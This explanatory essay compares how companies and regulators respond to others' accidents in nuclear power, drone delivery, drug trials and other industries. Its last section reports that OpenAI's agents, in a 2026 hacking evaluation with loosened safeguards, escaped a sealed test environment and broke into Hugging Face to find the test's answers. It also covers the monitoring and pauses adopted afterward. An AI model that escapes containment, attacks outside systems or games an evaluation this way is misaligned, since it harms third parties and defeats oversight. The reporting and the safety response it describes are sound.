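Japan had 54 reactors before the tsunami, and by May 2012 none was running. The government asked one plant, Hamaoka, to close in May 2011 because of the earthquake risk there, but it did not order all the reactors to stop. Most of the others stopped for routine inspections, which the law required about every 13 months, and then couldn't get permission to restart. Two reactors ran for about a year from July 2012, but Japan otherwise had almost no nuclear power until August 2015.

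Germany moved faster. Within days of the accident, the government ordered the seven oldest of its 17 reactors to stop for three months, and an eighth was already out of service. None of the eight restarted. That summer, parliament set closing dates for the other nine, and the last three shut in April 2023.

The United States had at least as much reason to worry about a shared design, since 23 of its reactors had the same basic type of containment as the damaged units at Fukushima. But the NRC let all US reactors keep running while it reviewed the accident. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, and it required plants with containments like Fukushima's to have reliable vents. Utilities bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them, and set up two national depots with spare equipment.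 The industry estimates that its improvements cost roughly $4 billion, or about $40 million per reactor. No US plant has since had an accident that tested the equipment.

### The price of stopping

The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied whether higher electricity prices caused deaths in Japan, where utilities had replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. They used these differences to estimate how far higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much deadlier very cold weather became when people used less heating. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

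Price may not have been the main reason people used less electricity, because the government was also running campaigns to save power. In a 2023 study, He and Tanaka found that most of the saving came from these appeals rather than from prices, and that the campaigns increased deaths on very hot days. Both studies still describe effects of the same shortage. Neither includes deaths from the extra air pollution, so the full toll was probably higher.

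In a 2022 study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier draft, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

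These figures depend on how researchers value a life and how many deaths they attribute to small increases in pollution. They also depend on what Germany would have done otherwise. A 2002 law had already committed the country to a gradual phase-out, and parliament had extended the reactors' lives a few months before Fukushima. If the closures also led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, the study overstates their cost.

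Germany's oldest reactors may have been more dangerous than average, but by a rough calculation they would have had to be at least ten times as dangerous to justify closing them. By 2011, the world's reactors had operated for a total of about 14,500 years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, or about one every 7,000 years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 700 years. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly €180 billion. Closing ten reactors would therefore avoid about €250 million a year in expected damage, which is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost.

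By the same calculation, a short halt could be worth the cost if there were a good chance of finding a fault like the one at Davis-Besse. Stopping ten reactors for three months would cost roughly €750 million to €2 billion at the German rate. The 1979 halt of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors was of this kind. It covered seven reactors that shared a known weakness, and each could restart once its owner had made specific changes. Japan's operators had no list of required changes for more than two years, because the country's new regulator did not bring its safety standards into force until July 2013.

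## Why have drone accidents seldom stopped other drone operators?

Amazon's delivery drones crashed or collided at least six times between September 2024 and November 2026, but its main American competitors, Zipline and Alphabet's Wing, seem to have kept flying throughout. This may seem surprising, because grounding a drone fleet costs far less than shutting down a reactor, as a van can usually bring the same parcel. Neither company would have had to announce a halt of a day or two, so the evidence that they kept flying is weaker than it is for self-driving cars.

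There are exceptions. Swiss Post grounded all its drones in 2019 because of a fault in its supplier's parachute. Britain restricted all drone flights near airports after sightings at Gatwick that nobody could trace to an operator.

### Amazon's crashes

On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones cut power to their propellers at a test range in Oregon, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Both measured their height with lidar, which bounces laser light off the ground. After a software update, false lidar readings caused the drones to register that they had already landed, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

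Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches underneath that closed when they touched the ground. It registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so one false lidar reading could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. It called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to perform their function. Sources also disagree about the trigger. Claims Journal blames light rain, but the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

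Amazon kept delivering to customers for about a month, then suspended the service in January 2025. A spokesman said the crashes were "not the primary reason" (DroneLife, 2025). The company explained that dust in Arizona could also disturb the altitude sensor. Amazon changed the software and made more than 5,000 test flights, and the FAA approved the changes on March 12. Deliveries resumed after more than two months, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

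A competitor could have learned from this to check whether a single faulty sensor could switch off its own drones in flight. But the press did not describe the missing switches until May, when Amazon was already flying again.

The next crash involved a hazard that other operators plausibly faced too. On October 1, 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Amazon's ground crews checked for new obstacles in the morning and around midday. That day they finished the first check at about 6:58, and workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes the agency's records. Any company that relied on occasional checks could have missed the crane.

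Amazon stopped flying in the Phoenix area after two of its drones hit a crane, and restarted on Friday, two days after the crash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in the system and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. That finding seems generous, because the drones have onboard equipment for avoiding obstacles and the second one flew into a crane that the first had just hit.

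Three more incidents followed within about a year of the crane collisions or soon after:

- In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It landed safely, and Amazon paid for the repair.
- In February 2026, another hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. It caused minor damage and a small grass fire, according to the OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026).
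- On November 20, 2026, a drone that had just delivered a package near Detroit struck a fiber-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbor's roof, tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026).

Amazon's drones struck cables twice, a year apart, which suggests that the company had not solved the problem after the first strike. Its MK30 drone drops parcels from about 13 feet, which can put it below the cables around a house. Wing and Zipline drones lower parcels on a line while hovering higher up, so they are probably less likely to hit cables. But a Wing drone came down on a power line in Logan, Australia, in 2022 and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers.

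These crashes barely slowed Amazon itself, so competitors had little to react to. In August 2026 the company announced plans to serve nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times as many as before (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*). Delivery companies were still expanding after the Detroit crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

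Amazon may have lost more territory to noise than to crashes. It left College Station, Texas, its longest-running market, in August 2025 after residents compared the drones to chain saws and a giant hive of bees. *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company paused its plans for Connecticut in October 2026 when officials asked about noise, wildlife and public involvement. A town that objects to one company's drone noise may well object to another's, so noise complaints could spread to competitors more easily than fear of crashes.

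### Approval company by company

American drone delivery companies fly under the FAA's Part 135, a set of rules for charter and small cargo airlines. The rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so each company needs its own exemptions from the parts that a drone can't meet. Amazon flew in Tolleson under Exemption 18601E. Each company also has operations specifications, a document that lists what it may fly and where. According to the FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Amazon Prime Air Package Delivery Operations in Detroit* (2026), Amazon needed its specifications amended for its proposed Detroit service, and the FAA studied the environmental effects of only that service in that area.

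This system makes it easy to restrict one company without restricting the others. An accident in one city also need not delay the same company's approval in another. The FAA was taking comments on Amazon's Detroit proposal when the drone hit the building in Richardson. Thirteen days later, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a drone industry trade body, supported Amazon's application in a letter that the FAA (2026) published, rather than treating the company as a threat to the industry's reputation. The agency completed its review in May with a finding of no significant environmental impact.

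But regulators may still restrict several companies at once, even when each has its own approval. The MD-11 grounding, China's freeze on robotaxi permits and the FDA's class-wide holds on gene therapy trials all did this.

### A child hurt at a drone show

Amazon's crashes caused no serious injuries, but an accident at a drone show did. On December 21, 2024, several drones fell out of formation during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed heart surgery. The operator was Sky Elements, a Texas company and one of the largest in the business.

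The city called off the second show planned for that evening. Within days, the FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver to fly drone shows. The agency did not ground other companies, although New Year's Eve, one of the busiest nights for drone shows, was about a week away. Some towns may have canceled other companies' shows out of caution, but nobody keeps a public count.

The FAA acted before investigators had published anything about the cause. In January, the NTSB's preliminary report described mistakes in setting up the show that had left the drones' flight paths out of position and closer to the crowd. Other companies could have made the same mistakes, but each could check its own setup procedure without cancelling shows.

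### One parachute, several hospitals

Swiss Post used drones made by the American company Matternet to carry laboratory samples between hospitals. In January 2019, one drone came down by parachute in Lake Zurich. Swiss Post stopped its flights and resumed them that spring. On May 9, another drone went into an emergency descent over Zurich, but its parachute line tore and it crashed in woodland near a group of young children, without hurting anyone.

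Swiss Post then grounded all its drones, including those serving hospitals in Lugano and Bern, and did not resume flights until early 2020. Those hospitals lost the service for more than half a year because of a crash in another city. Grounding their drones was reasonable because they had the same parachute, which was the last protection for people on the ground. Matternet strengthened the parachute's lines.

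Swiss Post was Matternet's customer and ran the flights itself, so the accident was partly its own and its pause was not a competitor's reaction. UPS is a better test of contagion. It had begun flying the same Matternet model to a hospital in North Carolina in March 2019. That October, while the Swiss drones were still grounded, the FAA certified UPS's drone subsidiary as an airline. Separate approvals in separate countries may have protected UPS. But Matternet had also had almost five months to fix the parachute, so the FAA was not necessarily overlooking a known defect.

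### Gatwick's missing operator

On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported drones near the runway. The airport closed for most of the next 33 hours, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police arrested two people and released them without charge. They never found out who was responsible, and one senior officer said at the time that there might not have been a drone.

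In March 2019 the British government widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometer to roughly five. Surveyors, photographers and hobbyists now needed permission to fly in places where they had flown freely. The government had been consulting on drone rules since the previous summer, so it might have widened the zone anyway, though probably not as quickly.

Ministers could not suspend the operator's approval because they didn't know who the operator was. A person willing to fly over a runway was already breaking the law, so a wider restricted zone would do little to stop them, and most of the burden fell on people who obeyed the rules.

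### Weighing the explanations

| Case | Worst harm | Was the operator known? | Who stopped or faced new limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 2024–2026 | Mostly property damage | Yes | Amazon, for two days near Phoenix and for over two months in early 2025 |
| Orlando, 2024 | One child badly hurt | Yes | Sky Elements |
| Swiss Post, 2019 | No injuries | Yes | All of Swiss Post's drone flights |
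| Gatwick, 2018 | No injuries, but mass disruption | No | Everyone flying drones near British airports |

The number of people hurt doesn't explain how widely the restrictions spread. Gatwick led to the broadest rules though no one was injured, while the accident that nearly killed a child affected only one company. But none of these accidents killed anyone, so they don't show how regulators or competitors would respond to a death.

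The industry's safety record can't rule out such a death either. FLYING reported in late 2025 that Wing and Zipline had together made more than 2 million deliveries. Even if none of those flights killed a bystander, the true rate could be as high as about one death in 670,000 flights, by the usual statistical rule that zero events in *n* trials are compatible with a rate of up to 3/*n*. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At one death per 670,000 flights, those deliveries would cause about 750 deaths a year. The real figure is probably far lower, but 2 million flights are too few to prove it.

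Low public attention also does little to explain how regulators behaved, since Orlando and Gatwick were both national news and the authorities responded in opposite ways. It may still explain why Amazon's competitors kept operating. Few people had ever received a parcel by drone, and a damaged garage roof was unlikely to make them ask Wing what it was doing about cables.

Visible differences between aircraft might help keep one delivery company's accident from stopping the others. Amazon's MK30 weighs more than 80 pounds, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, while Wing's standard drone weighs about 11. Drone shows lack this advantage because one company's lights look much like another's from the ground. The FAA still singled out Sky Elements, so a regulator evidently can distinguish between operators with similar aircraft as long as it knows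 who was flying.

The two remaining explanations are that the FAA approves each operator separately and that operators fly different machines. The Amazon cases can't show which one matters, because Wing and Zipline had both their own approvals and their own designs, and either could explain why the FAA took no action against them. The MD-11 grounding suggests that separate approvals offer little protection when companies fly the same model and the regulator suspects it has a dangerous defect. The UPS case is weak evidence for the opposite. A serious accident involving a drone model that several American companies fly would be a much better test.

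The approval system is also about to change. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace many of the individual exemptions and waivers for long-distance drone flights with common rules. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, cited the Tolleson crashes in its response as evidence of a "systemic problem". The rule was still not in force in late November 2026. Common rules will make it easier for new companies to start flying, but after a bad crash, a campaigner could ask the FAA to tighten Part 108 for everyone instead of having to challenge each company's exemptions separately.

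## How can a real reassessment be told from a signal?

When a company stops work after a competitor's accident, outsiders can see the pause but usually not what happens inside the company. Engineers may be replaying the accident on their own system, or they may be waiting for the news to die down. A reassessment is a check of a company's own system, prompted by another's accident, whose result could change what the company does. A signal is an action a company takes at least partly to change what outsiders believe, so the same pause can be both a reassessment and a signal.

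### Why a company might stop

The most straightforward reason for a company to pause is that it uses similar technology and doesn't know whether the same thing could happen to it. It may also be worried about its staff, as Toyota said it was in 2018. Its lawyers may advise a halt, because if the company carries on and then hurts someone in a similar way, the victim's lawyers can argue that it had a clear warning. It may hope that regulators will see less need for new rules if companies stop voluntarily, or it may just want to look responsible.

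Toyota's pause could have served most of these purposes. Carrier Management (2018) reported that Toyota had been working on a plan to team up with Uber and had not yet decided whether to buy Uber's self-driving software. Toyota therefore had a commercial reason to find out how that software had performed, and perhaps a reason to distance itself from Uber. Toyota's research unit said it had no first-hand information about the crash. None of this contradicts Toyota's stated concern for its test drivers.

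To judge a pause, it is more useful to ask whether anything the company did during it could have changed its plans than to ask why the company stopped. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and they matter less for safety than one might think. Engineers who use the time to search for a fault can find one even if the company stopped only to look responsible, and a company with sincere doubts can restart having learned nothing.

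### What a pause tells outsiders

Suppose that half of the companies in an industry would carry out a real review after a competitor's accident, and that 80% of those would pause while they did it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If pausing is cheap, many of the other companies will pause too, say 60% of them. Out of 100 companies, 40 pause and carry out a review, and 30 pause without one. The chance that a company that pauses is carrying out a real review is then:

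40 ÷ (40 + 30) = 57%

Outsiders already put the chance at 50%, so they have learned very little. If pausing is expensive, perhaps only 10% of the companies with no review planned will pause. Then 40 companies pause with a review and 5 without, so the chance that a paused company has a review planned is 40 ÷ 45, or 89%.

The result also depends on how common real reviews are to begin with:

| | If half of companies would carry out a review | If one in five would |
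| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap pause | 57% | 25% |
| Costly pause | 89% | 67% |

Someone who thinks real reviews are rare should remain fairly skeptical of a pause that costs the company little, but take an expensive one much more seriously.

A costly pause is informative only if the cost deters companies with no review planned more than it deters the others. This is plausible, because a company that is looking for a fault also gains the chance to find it before it hurts someone. But a very expensive pause would deter many careful companies too. If only 20% of the companies planning a review could afford to pause, and 10% of the others still did, the 89% would fall to 67%.

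Continuing to operate is also weak evidence of carelessness. In the low-cost case, a third of the companies that keep operating are conducting a real review, since engineers can often study logs or run simulations without stopping operations.

### When a check looks like a confession

Outsiders may also take a pause as a sign that the company shares the fault. Suppose 20% of companies share it, and 90% of those would pause, compared with 30% of the rest. A pause would then raise the estimated chance that a company has the fault from 20% to 43%, while carrying on would lower it to about 3%. A company that is fairly sure its system is sound, but would like to check, therefore has a reason to check quietly or not at all.

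In *Managing the Message* (2012), Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 45 US toy companies from 1998 to 2007. They scored about 37,500 news articles and blog posts as positive, negative or neutral, and sorted the companies' press releases by whether they announced technical or ceremonial actions. Technical actions dealt with the cause of a recall, as when Mattel had an independent council monitor its factories. Ceremonial actions drew attention elsewhere, as when Hasbro donated to a Pearl Harbor memorial fund.

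For a company that had recalled its own toys, technical actions reduced the damage to its coverage and ceremonial ones made it worse. The researchers expected the reverse when competitors had recalled toys, reasoning that a company that talked about its factories would remind people that it might have the same problem. The data did not support the prediction that technical actions would hurt, since the estimated penalty was tiny and not statistically significant, but ceremonial actions did help. When competitors' recalls and a company's own ceremonial actions were both one standard deviation above average, the combination added about two positive articles over two quarters, compared with an average balance of 31.

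This is a small effect, and a donation is very different from a halt in testing. FORRT's *Managing the Message*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later attempt to repeat the study, on data breaches, with mixed results. Still, the toy companies seem to have had little to lose or gain by announcing real checks after a competitor's recall. If that holds elsewhere, a company that mainly wants good press has more reason to make a gesture than to announce real checks.

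Companies can reduce the risk of looking guilty by acting together. In the example above, if every company pauses, a pause gives no information about any one of them, and the estimate stays at 20%. Carmakers may do something similar with recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* found that one recall tends to set off others soon afterward. The study covered 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013, and 73% of them came in clusters, according to *Study*, a summary in the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench. A cluster lasted 34 days on average, and the company that went first suffered a 67% larger stock price penalty than those that followed.

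Some clusters may have an innocent explanation, such as a defective part that several carmakers bought from one supplier. But if companies do wait until a competitor's trouble makes their own less conspicuous, a halt that follows a competitor's accident might have nothing to do with it. A company could be using the occasion to stop and fix an unrelated problem when doing so would hurt it less.

### Do companies act on their competitors' failures?

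The signalling example assumed that half of companies would carry out a real review. Nobody has measured that share, but there is good evidence from drug development that some companies change their plans when a competitor fails.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed about 10,600 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger measured how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a competitor dropped a related one, and compared this with the rate for projects that were treating the same disease and had been in phase II for the same time, but had no such recent news.

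| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own |
| --- | --- |
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies responded most to the failures that were most informative about their own drug, much as the FDA in 2003 stopped the trials that shared both a vector and a cell type with the French trial. There was also a sign of the competitive effect in diseases that few companies were working on, where a company became more likely to continue when a competitor whose drug had a different mechanism dropped out.

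The 109% increase started from a low base. Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so doubling that rate means they dropped roughly 5% over the two quarters after the most relevant kind of failure, instead of 2.4%. By Krieger's rough estimate, learning from competitors accounted for 129 of the 2,550 abandoned projects.

Two companies testing the same idea could also get their own bad results at about the same time, without either learning from the other. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and the results were very similar. Companies might also have used a competitor's failure as an excuse to cancel projects they had already effectively abandoned, so he tried counting projects with no further reported activity as abandoned too. The results still held. Whether the competitor had announced its failure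 in a press release made no significant difference, which suggests that companies were not just reacting to publicity.

One of his examples shows how much a company may give up. In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked in the same way, citing the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers pulled out of three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

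A company that ends a drug project loses most of what it has invested, and investors are more likely to be disappointed than to applaud. It therefore has little reason to end a promising project for show. A short pause, by contrast, often costs little and may win some goodwill.

The two decisions also protect different people. A company that ignores a competitor's failed trial mostly risks wasting its own money on a drug that doesn't work, so it has a strong incentive to pay attention. But much of the harm from a car crash or a radiation leak falls on strangers. Krieger's main results don't separate drugs that failed because they were dangerous from those that were ineffective, so we can't tell from them whether companies learn as readily when other people bear the risk.

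But his figures probably understate how often companies reassess, because a company that reviewed its drug and continued for good reasons looks the same in his data as one that never checked.

### What rocket launches can and can't show

The best-known evidence on learning from failure comes from rocket launches, but it concerns organizations' own failures. In 2010, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published a study of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they found that organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. They also found that after a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 79% of the knowledge from failures and 12% of the knowledge from successes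 would remain after two years.

Their argument about near misses does bear on competitors. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes a flight on which insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and little investigation followed. Insulation later broke off Columbia, destroying the shuttle and killing all seven crew members, and the investigation recommended 29 changes. If NASA could overlook a warning from its own shuttle because the flight had gone well, a company can presumably overlook one from a competitor's product even more easily.

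The 89% and 34% may not mean much, however. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the usual statistical method in this field can find learning where there is none. The method predicts whether each attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. They tried it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, and the results still showed significant learning from failure even though no learning was possible.

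Grouping attempts by how many failures came before them can create the appearance of learning even when the risk never changes. Each group except the last must be a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure starts the next group. Within a group, failure therefore always seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. Each failure also seems to make the next attempts safer, because a new run of successes usually follows it. In the simulations, standard significance tests gave a false positive about half the time instead of the intended 5%.

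Bennett and Snyder include Madsen and Desai's study in their list of those that used this kind of model. They didn't reanalyze its data, and they note that additional controls can reduce the problem. But when they applied a corrected method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. Their paper won a 2026 award from the journal that published it, and the award committee called the flaw fundamental (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*).

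Krieger's main estimates measure what companies did shortly after a particular failure, so they avoid the running totals. They are much better evidence on competitors than the rocket study is. The fall in unplanned outages at US nuclear plants after Three Mile Island also suggests that companies can learn from another company's accident, though inspectors were watching those plants.

### Six tests

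A few things that outsiders can observe make it more likely that a pause is a real reassessment:

1. A stated question. The company names something it doesn't know about its own system, such as whether its software could lose track of a person pushing a bicycle.
2. A link to the suspected cause. The question concerns what seems to have gone wrong in the accident. Early suspicions are often mistaken, so a sensible company may change the question as investigators publish more.
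3. A cost. The company gives up something it would rather keep, such as paying customers or its lead over a competitor.
4. A condition for resuming. The company says beforehand what it would have to find or fix before it starts again.
5. A published finding. It reports what it checked and what it found, even if it found no fault.
6. A lasting change. It alters its equipment, training or operating limits, and keeps the change after public attention has faded.

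An insincere company could pass some of these tests easily, since a press officer can write a good question in five minutes. A condition for resuming is riskier to fake, because everyone can see if the company restarts without meeting it. Cost and lasting change are probably the hardest to fake, because the company bears the expense whatever its motives.

An honest company could also fail some of these tests. Lawsuits and trade secrets may keep it from publishing what it found. A review that finds no fault may not lead to any change, so the absence of a change is weak evidence against a company that has published a convincing account of what it checked. Counting the tests a company passes would therefore be misleading.

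A journalist can apply the first four tests, or at least ask about them, on the day of the announcement, but the last two may take months or years.

### The historical pauses

The table applies the tests to the main cases from self-driving cars, gene therapy and nuclear power. "Unclear" means that company statements and press coverage don't settle the point, so the company may have done more than it made public. The gene therapy groups are the cystic fibrosis and hemophilia researchers who stopped after Jesse Gelsinger's death. The nuclear column covers the seven Babcock & Wilcox reactors that the NRC shut down in 1979 and the inspections that the industry's own institute, INPO, began afterward.

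| Test | Toyota | Nvidia | nuTonomy | Gene therapy groups | US nuclear operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated question | None | Broad: what it could learn from the crash | Whether it met the city's safety requirements | Whether their own studies had problems | Whether other plants had the same weaknesses |
| Link to suspected cause | Indirect, through its test drivers | Possible, as Uber's supplier | Partial | Yes, to Penn's mistakes | Yes, to the equipment and operator training |
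| Cost | Some weeks of road tests | Unclear | About a week of road tests | Delayed research | Up to three months' output from seven reactors |
| Condition for resuming | None | Vague | The city's approval | The end of the review, by implication | Specific repairs and retraining |
| Published finding | Unclear | Unclear | From the city, not the company | None in Thompson's account | INPO keeps its plant ratings secret |
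| Lasting change | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None in Thompson's account | New equipment, training and regular inspections |

Toyota's pause shows the least sign of a technical reassessment. Toyota said only that it would resume at an appropriate time. By early May 2018 it expected to be back on public roads within a few weeks, according to techyes' *Toyota self driving car test proving ground michigan*. The same article describes permits Toyota had just filed for a 60-acre closed course in Michigan, where it would test situations too risky for public roads. Toyota had probably planned the course before the crash, since a company rarely finds and designs a site that size in six weeks. The pause also cost Toyota little, because it had no paying robotaxi passengers to lose. It was most likely a break for the drivers, as Toyota said, with some benefit to the company's image.

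As a supplier to Uber, Nvidia may have had access to information that Toyota lacked. But its spokesman's other remarks, which Edelstein quotes, were general comments about the technology's difficulty and the need for caution. Nvidia's pause could have been a real reassessment, but the remarks don't establish that it was. A short public note on what Nvidia had checked before restarting would have shown whether it was.

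In nuTonomy's case, the city carried out the review, which included a closer look at where the cars could drive, according to Boston 25 News' *Self-driving cars back on the streets in Boston's Seaport*. The city's requirements included a competent driver in the driver's seat at all times. That turned out to be relevant because the operator in Tempe had been looking away from the road, though officials did not know this for certain at the time.

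nuTonomy's own *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2018) is more revealing. It covers January to March, the quarter of the halt, but mentions neither the halt nor the Uber crash. Its section on what the company had learned discusses how traffic lights, double parking and the number of cyclists differ from city to city. nuTonomy may have reviewed its driver training privately and seen no reason to tell the city. But the report went to the officials who had just stopped its tests, so it was an obvious place to mention such a review.

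From June 2018, nuTonomy's cars were to carry a second person. The company may have learned this from the crash in Tempe, where Uber's car had only one operator, but it is unclear whether nuTonomy added the second person because of the crash or had used one all along.

Among the voluntary pauses, those by the gene therapy groups are the strongest case for a real reassessment. The groups could compare their own work with Penn's specific failings, and they were giving patients experimental treatments, so a fault could have hurt someone very soon. Sincere doubt is therefore a more plausible motive for them than for a company that could keep its cars off the road.

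The nuclear operators meet the tests best, but the NRC chose the question and the conditions for the 1979 halt. The seven reactors are therefore a good example of a reassessment, but they provide little evidence about whether their owners would have carried one out unprompted. The utilities founded INPO themselves, so it is better evidence of what companies will do on their own. Its inspections were real, even though the utilities had strong reasons to impress regulators and the public.

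Overall, the voluntary pauses look more like sincere caution with little follow-through than mere show. No company in the table published findings from its own review before restarting. The ordered halts look more thorough partly because a regulator has to write down what it wants and a company does not. Some of the voluntary reviews may have been just as thorough.

A real reassessment can also happen without a pause. Four competing developers, for example, pooled their cases of severe immune reactions in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This was the most useful thing they did, and checking only for an announced joint halt would have missed it.

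## How did other AI labs respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform where companies and researchers share AI models, reported that an intruder had got into part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the intruder as an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible.

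OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had loosened some of their safety restrictions for the test. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents left the test environment and hundreds took part in the attack.

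Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often keep transcripts of what their models do in tests. OpenAI's competitors could therefore search their old transcripts for similar behavior without stopping any work, an advantage that Uber's competitors lacked in 2018.

### OpenAI's first pause

After the break-in, OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume once it met new security requirements. OpenAI also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI already considered its largest reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work, because they can give very capable models access to tools and networks.

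OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) first publicly disclosed the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training.

OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On August 6 it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous abilities, this level is "Critical." The company paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking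 risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn reports that the two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, so the break-in almost certainly prompted the pause. The concern about Astra probably explains more of what came later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. Astra's release also slipped by some weeks, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the halt after the break-in.

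OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It had focused on internal use of its agents and on its largest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such tests and all reinforcement learning with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Continuing to commit that computing power is better evidence of a real change than a two-week halt.

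OpenAI also based a test for later models on the break-in. It gave them very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own model and published the result in a post that said Astra would be available soon.

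OpenAI sought an outside view from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days working at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). AI executives had been pressing OpenAI for details since July (Fortune, 2026). They waited five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, compared with the 20 months between the Uber crash and the NTSB's report.

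The investigators studied the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13. They said that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They did not set out to test whether OpenAI's new controls would work.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the OpenAI incident as the reason. The company wanted to know whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It could check this before OpenAI had published a full technical account.

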